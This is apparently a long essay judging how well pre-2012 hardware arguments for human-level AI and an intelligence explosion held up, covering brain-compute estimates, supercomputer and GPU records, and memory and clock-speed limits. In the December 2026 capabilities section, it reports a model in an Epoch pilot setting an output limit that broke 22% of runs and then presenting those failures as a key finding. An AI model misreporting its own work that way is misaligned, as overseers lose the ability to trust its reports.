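# Which pre-2012 arguments about hardware and AI takeoff held up

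## What was claimed before 2012 and how to judge it

The hardware argument about artificial intelligence is that the falling price of computing power will lead to machines as capable as people, and then to machines far more capable. A small group of writers developed it between the late 1980s and 2011. During that time a computer beat the world chess champion, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation.

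The argument rests on a 1965 idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would therefore outdo them at designing machines, and its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The later writers proposed dating it by estimating the human brain's computing power and projecting when steadily improving hardware would match it.

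### The writers and where they published

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computation a brain performs and predicted when computers would match it, in books published in 1988 and 1999. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI as a field, published a mathematical analysis of AI's time scale in 1985. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, introduced the word "singularity" to a wider public in a talk at a NASA symposium in 1993. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

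The younger writers mostly knew one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who had trained in computational neuroscience, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote about the economics of copied minds and doubted that change would come suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university training, co-founded the Singularity Institute in California, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published Carl Shulman's work, including *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010).

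Little of this appeared in academic journals. One exception was *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a long treatment of the idea by the philosopher David Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers remarked there that the discussion had mostly taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops, perhaps because its speculative flavour put academics off. One such forum was the Extropians mailing list, an email group of technological optimists on which Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all argued in the 1990s. Writers in such settings seldom spell out their premises, since their readers can fill them in. Yudkowsky's web page *Singularity Analysis*, for example, began as a reply to Bostrom, Hanson, Max More and others in an online colloquium, and it opens with an apology for being written only for people who already knew the issues.

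### The basic terms

Strictly, Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. In this literature, the name usually refers more loosely to the regular doubling of computing power per dollar. Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary processor step, such as adding two whole numbers. Later writers preferred the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of computation and FLOP per second measure speed, so a computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

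An AI model requires computation once to train it and again each time it is used, which is called inference. Estimates of the brain's operations per second cover only the computation needed to run a mind. Hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many useful operations per second as a brain, therefore does not determine how much computation it takes to produce a mind worth running.

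It also leaves open how the operations must follow one another. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a short piece on "human equivalent processing power", applies Amdahl's law, which says that extra processors speed up only the part of a task they can share. If thinking is a long chain of steps, each waiting for the one before, many chips could together match the brain's total and still think slowly. *HEPP* also points out that the brain itself works in parallel on an enormous scale, which is a good reason to expect otherwise.

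"Human-level AI" is the least clearly defined of these terms. Chalmers meant a system at least as intelligent as an average person. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described a more demanding standard, programs that can substitute for people in almost every field, including AI research. The two definitions are far apart, and AI in 2026 falls somewhere between them. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Writers describe a takeoff by its speed and by how many people or organisations share in it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI that improves AI.

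### The hardware argument, premise by premise

The clearest statement of the argument comes from two people who doubted part of it. In October 2010 Shulman and Sandberg gave a talk at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich, and Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised it on his blog. They attributed variants of the following to Moravec, Solomonoff and the technology writer James Martin:

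1. Moore's law will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap, by 2040 for example.
2. Once they are cheap, human-level AI will follow within thirty years.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion.
4. So there will be an intelligence explosion by 2070.

The conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), is more cautious about the outcome but bolder about the timing. It predicts only human-level AI, "probably" before 2060, with the software arriving no more than two decades after the hardware. It also lists Vinge among the proponents.

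The premises form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. For illustration, someone who gives the hardware premise 90%, the software premise 60% and the explosion premise 70% should put the chance of an explosion by this route at about 38%. AI could also arrive in some way that has little to do with cheap brain-scale processors, in which case the conclusion would come true even though the argument for it was bad.

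**The hardware premise** combines a trend in computing power with a target, the power needed to match the brain. Sandberg found it "pretty plausible" and most critics didn't dispute it, but the target was less settled than the trend. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported on a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which might leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion.

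At one doubling every two years, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or 20 years, and a factor of ten billion takes 33 doublings, or 66 years. The most pessimistic and most optimistic people in the room therefore disagreed by less than half a century, provided the doubling continued. Vinge recognized that it might stop. If brains were that powerful, he wrote, hardware progress might flatten out in the early 2000s, because nobody would have machines capable of automating the design of better hardware. In that case, there might never be a singularity.

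**The software premise**, that cheap processors would lead to the programs to run on them, is the argument's central causal claim and the one critics usually attacked. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier disagreed with it. In his essay *One Half a Manifesto*, on the website Edge, he argued that large programs become brittle and fill up with legacy code, and that the parts of a system improve at different rates. His example was an indexing program that caused congestion because hard disks had improved faster than the interfaces to them. Chalmers argued more directly that software was the biggest bottleneck, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that extrapolating hardware was therefore a poor guide to dates. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was sceptical on similar grounds.

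The proponents conceded more on this point than one might expect. Vinge thought developing the software would be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably need hardware well beyond the brain's. Yudkowsky derived a date from hardware trends in 1996, but later marked the page obsolete and, as Chalmers noted, stopped endorsing the date or the argument. Shulman and Sandberg reviewed the evidence that better hardware makes better AI and judged the link real but weak in many domains. They focused on takeoff, which they argued would be sharper if the software breakthrough came late.

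The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose rejected the software premise, arguing that no computational machine could reproduce human thought, whatever the date or the price of hardware. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine might do everything a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers set their objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Judging by behaviour also makes the old forecasts testable, because anyone can check what a system does.

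Sandberg gave **the explosion premise** a milder rating of "moderately plausible". He argued that people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and that evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, added that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time someone writes it to run it far faster than human thought.

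Critics of this premise looked for things that would slow the process down. Sandberg once asked a mailing list which limit would bind first, and suggested economic growth, investment, the time experiments take, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, treated his list as a set of objections and argued against each one. Hanson accepted that AI would transform the economy but disputed how sudden and how local the change would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published his long exchange with Yudkowsky as a book.

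Chalmers kept the argument that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence but rejected using hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive. He allowed "centuries" for its arrival where others allowed decades, though he still thought it more likely than not before 2100.

### How to judge an old forecast

These writers predicted dates ranging from 2000 to about 2070, but a date is the least informative part of a forecast. A forecaster can get the date wrong despite understanding what was going on, or get it right by luck.

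It is more useful to split each argument into four parts: a premise about inputs, a causal link, an outcome and a date. In the first half of the hardware argument, the input is cheap brain-scale computing, the causal link is that such computing leads people to the software, the outcome is human-level AI, and the date is two or three decades after the hardware. One can then check the input and the outcome separately, and check whether the causal link would match events if the date were moved.

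The video telephone shows how a forecast can be right about the cause and badly wrong about when the input will arrive. AT&T began selling its Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970, and its managers expected about a million sets in use by 1980. The input was cheaper cameras and transmission, and the link was that people would choose to see each other once it cost little more than a voice call. Almost nobody bought the service, which cost far more than an ordinary telephone line, and AT&T gave it up. The link fits well if the date is moved by four decades, because by then cameras and bandwidth were nearly free and video calls had become ordinary.

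The reverse case, a correct prediction from a faulty argument, is more likely to mislead. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that oil production in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, and for decades people cited the forecast as a triumph. But Hubbert had reasoned that the country had a fixed stock of recoverable oil, and that output would decline for good once producers had used about half of it. Drillers later learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 record. New techniques and higher prices had enlarged the stock that Hubbert assumed was fixed.

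A defender of Hubbert could reply that conventional oil did roughly what he expected, or that the true peak is still to come. The first reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. Any forecaster whose date has passed could make the second, so a later date should count only if the cause is still the one the forecaster named. The same restriction applies to AI. Kurzweil's dates, as Chalmers read them, depended on copying the brain. If human-level AI arrives on time and nobody has copied a brain, Kurzweil should get credit for the date but not for that argument.

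This gives four possible verdicts. An argument *held* if its proposed cause worked as described and at about the time described. It *failed on timing* if the cause worked but earlier or later than predicted, as with the Picturephone. It *failed on mechanism* if the cause did not work as described, regardless of when the outcome occurred. It is *not yet tested* if the conditions for its prediction have not occurred. Adding a condition afterwards could excuse almost any failed forecast, so this last verdict applies only to arguments whose authors stated the condition at the time.

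### What AI can and cannot do in December 2026

AI now solves mathematical problems that defeated people for generations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places the important zeros of a certain function on a single line. It gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann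 Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided Claude for months, but AI does not always need that much expert help. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt (summarised in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

The same generation of models cannot yet do an ordinary research job unsupervised. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of the six met it. In the first round, in October, the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried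 to automate Epoch*, warned against equating this with two thirds of an employee, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work had a person submitted it. The models failed mostly through poor judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Models did better at coding and data analysis, and Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Results on freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of paid projects to a professional's standard, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark came out.

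Whether this is human-level AI depends on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, took it to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. That definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. By Shulman and Armstrong's standard, which requires AI that can substitute for people in almost every field, this is plainly not human-level AI. Most of the pre-2012 arguments about takeoff start from something like that stricter standard, so as of December 2026 there is only early and partial evidence about them. The arguments about how AI would get this far are much easier to check.

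## Matching the brain's computing power

Early forecasters had to estimate the brain's computing power indirectly. Moravec worked out how much computing it would take to do the job of a small part of the nervous system, one whose function engineers already knew how to program, and scaled that figure up to the whole brain. Bostrom based his estimate on the number of signals that pass between neurons. Their answers differ by a factor of a thousand, and most later estimates use one method or the other.

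### Counting from the retina and from the synapses

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared this with robot vision, his own field, in which a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. He took the retina to process about ten images a second, which gives:

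1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. He put the brain at 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. His web page *Robot Predictions Evolution* explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

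Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He assumed instead that an efficient program could do the job of a cluster of a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, started from the brain's parts and multiplied four numbers:

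10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

Bostrom estimated that the brain performs about 10^17 operations per second. He counted each bit sent across a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another, as one operation. He meant this as an upper limit. Neurons often fire in large synchronised groups because a single signal would be lost in the noise, so much of the signalling is redundant and the useful total could be far smaller. For the low end of his range, he used Moravec's estimate of 10^14.

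*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, collected these estimates and many others. Kurzweil's first estimate, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), follows Bostrom's method with 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, giving 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also scaled up from programs that imitate parts of the brain. A program for locating sounds implied 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain, and a simulated patch of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, implied 10^15. He settled on 10^16 to be safe, and allowed as much as 10^19 for a simulation that preserved an individual's personality.

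Estimates at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described varied even more. In *Ultracomputers*, Bell (1992) named NEC's SX3 as the fastest computer of that year, with a peak of 22 billion FLOP per second. The optimists thought the brain was a thousand times as powerful as computers of the time, which implied at most about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, while the pessimists' factor of ten billion implied as many as 2 × 10^20. Moravec's and Bostrom's figures both lie in between.

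### Whether the retina is typical

Moravec's method has two weak points, the work he assigned to the retina and the step from the retina to the brain.

Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina covers only the detection of edges and movement. Carlsmith notes that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

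The scaling factor is just as uncertain. Moravec's factor of 100,000 assumes a very small retina. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put the retina's volume at about 0.4 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large. Scaling by the number of neurons gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by the number of synapses gives 100,000 to a million. With Moravec's estimate of the retina's computing power, the whole brain could need anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second.

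In 1998 Sandberg disputed Moravec's use of the retina to estimate the brain's computing power. He objected that the retina is highly optimised and stereotyped, with tissue unlike the rest of the brain, and he preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina had evolved unusually small, tightly packed neurons, so scaling up by neuron count would understate the brain's computing power. He added that because vision matters so much to survival, the retina probably computes more per unit of volume than average brain tissue. Bostrom similarly expected more redundancy in the cortex than in the retina. If Moravec and Bostrom were right, Moravec's estimate is too high. But the retina probably also learns less than the cortex, and nobody knows how much computation learning adds.

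Later models of the retina imply higher estimates than Moravec's. Batty and colleagues (2017) and Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict when individual retinal cells fire. Carlsmith estimates that these networks use between 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP per second for each output fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaled to the whole brain, they imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gave this range little weight, partly because predicting every pulse is harder than delivering the useful information. EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, needs only about 10^10 FLOP per second to process ten images a second. It would be odd if the retina alone, which cannot recognise objects, needed a thousand times as much.

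### What Deep Blue shows

Moravec found support for his estimate in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer of the time needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, in which case Moravec's estimate would lead us to expect a close match.

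This adds almost nothing, because he had no separate evidence for the figure of one-thirtieth. If Deep Blue had been ten times slower, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible for a brain that evolved to do other things.

The coincidence also did not hold for later chess programs. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while running on a personal computer and examining about 8 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength while running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. By Moravec's conversion, that is about 320 MIPS, or one three-hundred-thousandth of a brain's computing power. A chess machine's speed depends mostly on how wasteful its search is, so it is a poor measure of the brain's computing power.

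### How much neural detail matters

The widest disagreement is over how closely a program must simulate what each neuron does. At any moment a neuron either fires or stays silent, depending on the signals that have reached it. Carlsmith worked out how much computing power increasingly detailed models would need to calculate whether each of the brain's 100 billion neurons fires.

| Model of a neuron | What it calculates | FLOP per second, whole brain |
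|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial neural network | A simple function of the summed input, every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | Two equations that reproduce firing patterns, every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | Currents through the cell's membrane, every tenth of a millisecond | 10^17 |
| Neural network of Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) | An imitation of a detailed simulated cell, including its branches | 10^21 |
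| Cell model of Hay and colleagues (2011) | The detailed biophysics of one type of cortical cell | Perhaps 10^24 |

Carlsmith judged the Hodgkin–Huxley level more than sufficient. Simpler models already predict the firing of real neurons fairly well. Artificial networks perform complicated tasks with the crudest units in the table, and they still work when engineers swap one simple function for another, which suggests that the exact response of each unit matters little. The network of Beniaguev and colleagues is the main evidence that real neurons do much more. But a large network can imitate something simple inefficiently, so its size doesn't establish a minimum for the computation needed to model a neuron.

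Estimating a system's computing power by counting its parts can also go badly wrong when nobody understands how the system works. Carlsmith illustrated this with Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI and scientific work that has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The true figure is about 10^14. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's useful work in the same way.

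Bostrom's estimate contains a simpler mistake. He assumed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second, while Carlsmith considered it more likely that the average is between once a second and once every ten seconds. Correcting only this rate lowers Bostrom's estimate from 2.5 × 10^17 to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, which removes most of the thousandfold gap between his estimate and Moravec's.

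In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10%. A physical argument supports the higher figure. Erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, and Carlsmith calculated that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP per second. The argument isn't conclusive, because the brain may not work by erasing bits as chips do.

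All these figures are for doing the brain's tasks, and copying a particular brain could take far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of whole brain emulation gave figures from 10^15 to 10^43, depending on the level of detail. Most participants at a workshop on the subject expected emulation to need between 10^18 and 10^25.

Recent language models make it seem less likely that Moravec's figure of 10^14 FLOP per second was too low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) for each word fragment it produces. At about two FLOP per parameter, producing 50 fragments a second takes roughly 4 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a twenty-fifth of Moravec's figure. At that speed, the model writes competent prose and code faster than any person can type. The comparison doesn't cover everything the brain does,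 since the model doesn't control a body or go on learning from experience as people do.

### The predicted dates and the record

Bostrom extrapolated from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and his upper figure between 2015 and 2024. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), he used a longer doubling time of two years but a newer starting point, and expected the upper figure "before 2019".

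Moravec also expected supercomputers to be fast enough within a decade, but didn't think that would matter. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. Companies have since spent far more than that on training AI models. He cared about when a machine costing about $1,000 would match the brain, and predicted home computers of that power before 2030. Kurzweil, whose estimate of the brain's computing power was much higher, expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020. His 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave a date of about 2023.

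The TOP500 list, the usual record of supercomputer speed, ranks machines twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations. This test, called Linpack, measures sustained speed using 64-bit numbers. Chip makers usually advertise peak speed, often using numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The chip figures below come from Nvidia's specifications and launch prices.

| Forecast | Speed required | Predicted date | What happened | Precision | Verdict |
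|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, low estimate, best supercomputer | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005 | 64-bit, sustained | Held |
| Bostrom, high estimate, best supercomputer | 10^17 | 2015–2024; later "before 2019" | Summit reached 1.2 × 10^17 in June 2018 | 64-bit, sustained | Held |
| Moravec, home computer | 10^14 | Before 2030 | RTX 3080 card, $699, 1.2 × 10^14 in 2020 | 16-bit, peak | Held for speed, not yet for memory |
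| The same | 10^14 | Before 2030 | RTX 5090 card, $1,999, 1.0 × 10^14 in 2025 | 32-bit, peak | The same |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 computer | 2 × 10^16 | About 2020 to 2023 | RTX 5080 card, $999, 2.3 × 10^14 in 2025 | 16-bit, peak | Failed on timing |

China's Sunway TaihuLight came just short of Bostrom's upper figure in 2016, with 93 petaflop/s, or 9.3 × 10^16, a score that *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) still lists. His dates hold even for the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, which Japan's Fugaku passed in 2020. In November 2026 the fastest listed machine was China's LineShine, at 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10^18, according to TOP500 (2026). That is more than 20,000 times Moravec's estimate and more than 2,000 times Carlsmith's.

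The list probably understates how much computing power exists. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, said in The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine would not make the top five if the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, submitted their systems. By 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis held about 200,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. Their combined theoretical peak is about 2 × 10^20 operations per second, as much as the most pessimistic participants in the 1992 workshop thought a brain might need.

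Low precision is a fair basis for comparison with the brain, since Bostrom counted only five bits per neural signal, and AI models run well on 16-bit numbers and often on shorter ones. But the choice of precision matters a great deal. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* reports 3.3 exaflop/s for SoftBank's CHIE-4 in a separate mixed-precision ranking from November 2025. CHIE-4 came only fifth in that ranking, yet its score exceeds LineShine's at 64 bits.

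Moravec's price also needs adjusting for inflation, since $1,000 in 1998 bought about as much as $2,000 in 2025. At the adjusted price, his forecast came true several years early at 16-bit precision and just about came true at 32-bit precision. This required graphics cards, as a desktop processor alone is still more than ten times too slow. His 1988 forecast, that a $10,000 computer would perform 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, was too cautious. In 2017 the GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card, exceeded that speed at 32-bit precision.

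Kurzweil's thousand-dollar machine is late by any of these measures. The RTX 5080 falls short of 2 × 10^16 by a factor of almost 90 at 16 bits, and by more than 20 even with 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values. Data-centre chips come closer at a much higher price. Nvidia's B200, which its chief executive priced at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, peaks at about 2.3 × 10^15 at 16 bits, so matching Kurzweil's estimate for the brain takes nine of them and about $300,000. Nvidia's Rubin chip, announced in January 2026, reaches 5 × 10^16 at 4 bits, but it isn't a consumer product. Computing prices are still falling as Kurzweil described, but more slowly, so his forecast was wrong about the timing.

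### Memory fell behind

Moravec and Bostrom both concluded that memory would not be a limiting factor. Computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and they expected this to continue. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total, and noted that this gave the brain the same ratio as a computer.

The ratio of memory to computing speed has since fallen sharply. An RTX 5090 performs 10^14 operations per second at 32 bits but has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, about one three-thousandth of what Moravec estimated the brain requires. This shortage of memory already limits which models people can run at home. DeepSeek-V3 needs only a small fraction of that card's computing speed, but its 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so holding them would take more than twenty such cards.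 Eugene Izhikevich also ran short of memory when he simulated a brain-sized network of neurons. According to Carlsmith, he couldn't store 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths and had to regenerate the network's wiring at every step.

Moving data is as much of a problem as storing it. Linpack reuses each number many times once the processor has fetched it, so a machine with slow memory can still score well. A second benchmark, HPCG, spends most of its time fetching data. LineShine leads that ranking too, but with 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second, 1% of its Linpack score. El Capitan, the American machine that led the previous year, showed about the same ratio in TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). Simulating a brain synapse by synapse probably resembles HPCG more than Linpack, because the computer must fetch each synapse's strength for just one or two operations. No listed supercomputer has reached Bostrom's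 10^17 on HPCG.

The forecasters were right about arithmetic but not memory. Memory prices would have to fall very sharply for the memory part of Moravec's home computer forecast to come true by 2030.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 300 megahertz in mid-1997 and at 3.8 gigahertz by the end of 2004, almost thirteen times as fast. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip could briefly reach 6.2 gigahertz, whereas growth at the 1990s rate would have led to speeds of thousands of gigahertz.

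The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance, times the square of its voltage, times the clock frequency. Each new generation of chips scaled a transistor's length and width by about 0.7, which halved its area. Capacitance and voltage also scaled by 0.7, and frequency by 1.4. Power per transistor therefore halved (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5), and the heat from each square millimetre stayed the same. In the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors had begun to leak current even when switched off. If the voltage is fixed and everything else scales as before, power per transistor stays the same while its area halves, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

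Clock speeds therefore flattened at about the time Vinge had thought hardware progress might, but the cause was heat rather than chips becoming too hard to design. Total computing power kept growing.

Computing power grew because designers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. The leading supercomputers now have slower clocks than a desktop computer of 2004. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz with 304 cores each, according to *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and the machine has almost 14 million cores. It reached 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so a suitable problem can use most of that parallel capacity. Neural networks suit such machines well because most of their work is multiplications that can run in parallel.

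Specialised circuits added another large gain. Graphics chips already performed the same calculation on thousands of pixels at once, and from 2017 Nvidia added units that only multiply small matrices at low precision. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so many 16-bit multipliers fit into the space of one 64-bit multiplier. Moravec had remarked that a general-purpose machine might need ten times the resources of one built for a single task. He thought the general machine was worth the extra resources because research tasks change. AI research eventually settled on one task, multiplying matrices, and researchers adopted specialised chips for it.

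Moravec's other expectations about hardware were less accurate. He believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year by the late 1990s and might accelerate further. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. At one doubling a year, they would have reached his 100 million MIPS by 2017, but they took until 2020 at 16-bit precision and until 2025 at 32-bit precision. His forecast of "before 2030" still held because it left ample time for slower growth.

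Bostrom also expected quantum dots and single-electron transistors, which exploit the wave behaviour of electrons, to begin replacing ordinary transistors within about ten years. This forecast was wrong about the technology. Commercial processors still use ordinary transistors, and quantum dots are sold in television screens to improve their colours. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors with new insulating materials, fin-shaped channels and, from 2019, extreme ultraviolet light to print the patterns. In 1998 Bostrom had listed extreme ultraviolet light among several possible ways forward, along with stacked layers and large numbers of moderately fast processors, and all three are now in use.

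### Bostrom's warning and his choice of measure

Bostrom was also more careful about how far to trust the trend. In 1998 he wrote that Moore's law "probably hasn't got much predictive power beyond, say, the next fifteen years". He added that computing power might keep doubling after 2012, but that nobody could use the law to argue that it would.

The record of the fastest supercomputer supports him. From the end of 1997 to June 2008, when IBM's Roadrunner became the first to exceed 10^15 operations per second on Linpack, the top speed doubled about every 13 months. Over the next ten years, up to Summit, it doubled every 17 months, and from Summit to LineShine, in June 2026, every 23 months. The TOP500 list of November 2026 had only 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever. Part of the slowdown is due to missing entries, because the big spenders have moved to AI data centres that they don't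 submit to the list.

In a postscript added in August 2000, Bostrom recommended measuring how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys, and suggested $100 million. He reasoned that because computers were becoming more parallel, processor speed and chip density might no longer keep pace with total computing power. This was good advice, because clock speeds stalled about four years later, and forecasters who tracked processor speed would have wrongly concluded that progress had ended.

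His measure still doesn't specify what kind of computing to count. In 1997 the US government ordered a 3-teraflop machine for $94 million, or about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second for $100 million. At the 2020 prices Carlsmith gives, about $1 billion for the Fugaku supercomputer and $10,000 for a V100 chip, $100 million bought about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second at 64 bits on Fugaku or 10^18 at 16 bits on V100s. The first figure implies that computing per dollar doubled every 20 months, and the second every 15. Fugaku's price includes years of development and the V100's covers only the chip, so the true gap between the two is smaller, but much of the recent progress has come from using less precise arithmetic. That source of growth will run out, since numbers cannot get much shorter than 4 bits.

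Performance per dollar is already improving more slowly for consumer chips. At launch prices, $1,000 spent on an RTX 3080 in 2020 bought 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits, and the same amount spent on an RTX 5080 in 2025 bought 2.3 × 10^14. Adjusting for inflation raises the gain from a third to about 60%, in a little over four years. Weak competition and demand from data centres probably kept prices up, but consumers got a small fraction of what yearly doubling would have given them.

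Slower doubling also makes forecasts more sensitive to errors in estimating the brain's computing power. At the pace of the early 2000s, an estimate that was too low by a factor of a thousand would have made a forecast 11 years too early. At the pace since 2018, the same error makes it 19 years too early. If matching the brain takes 10^21 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith considers unlikely, the machines on the TOP500 list will not reach that level until the early 2040s.

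## Whether more computing power brought more intelligence

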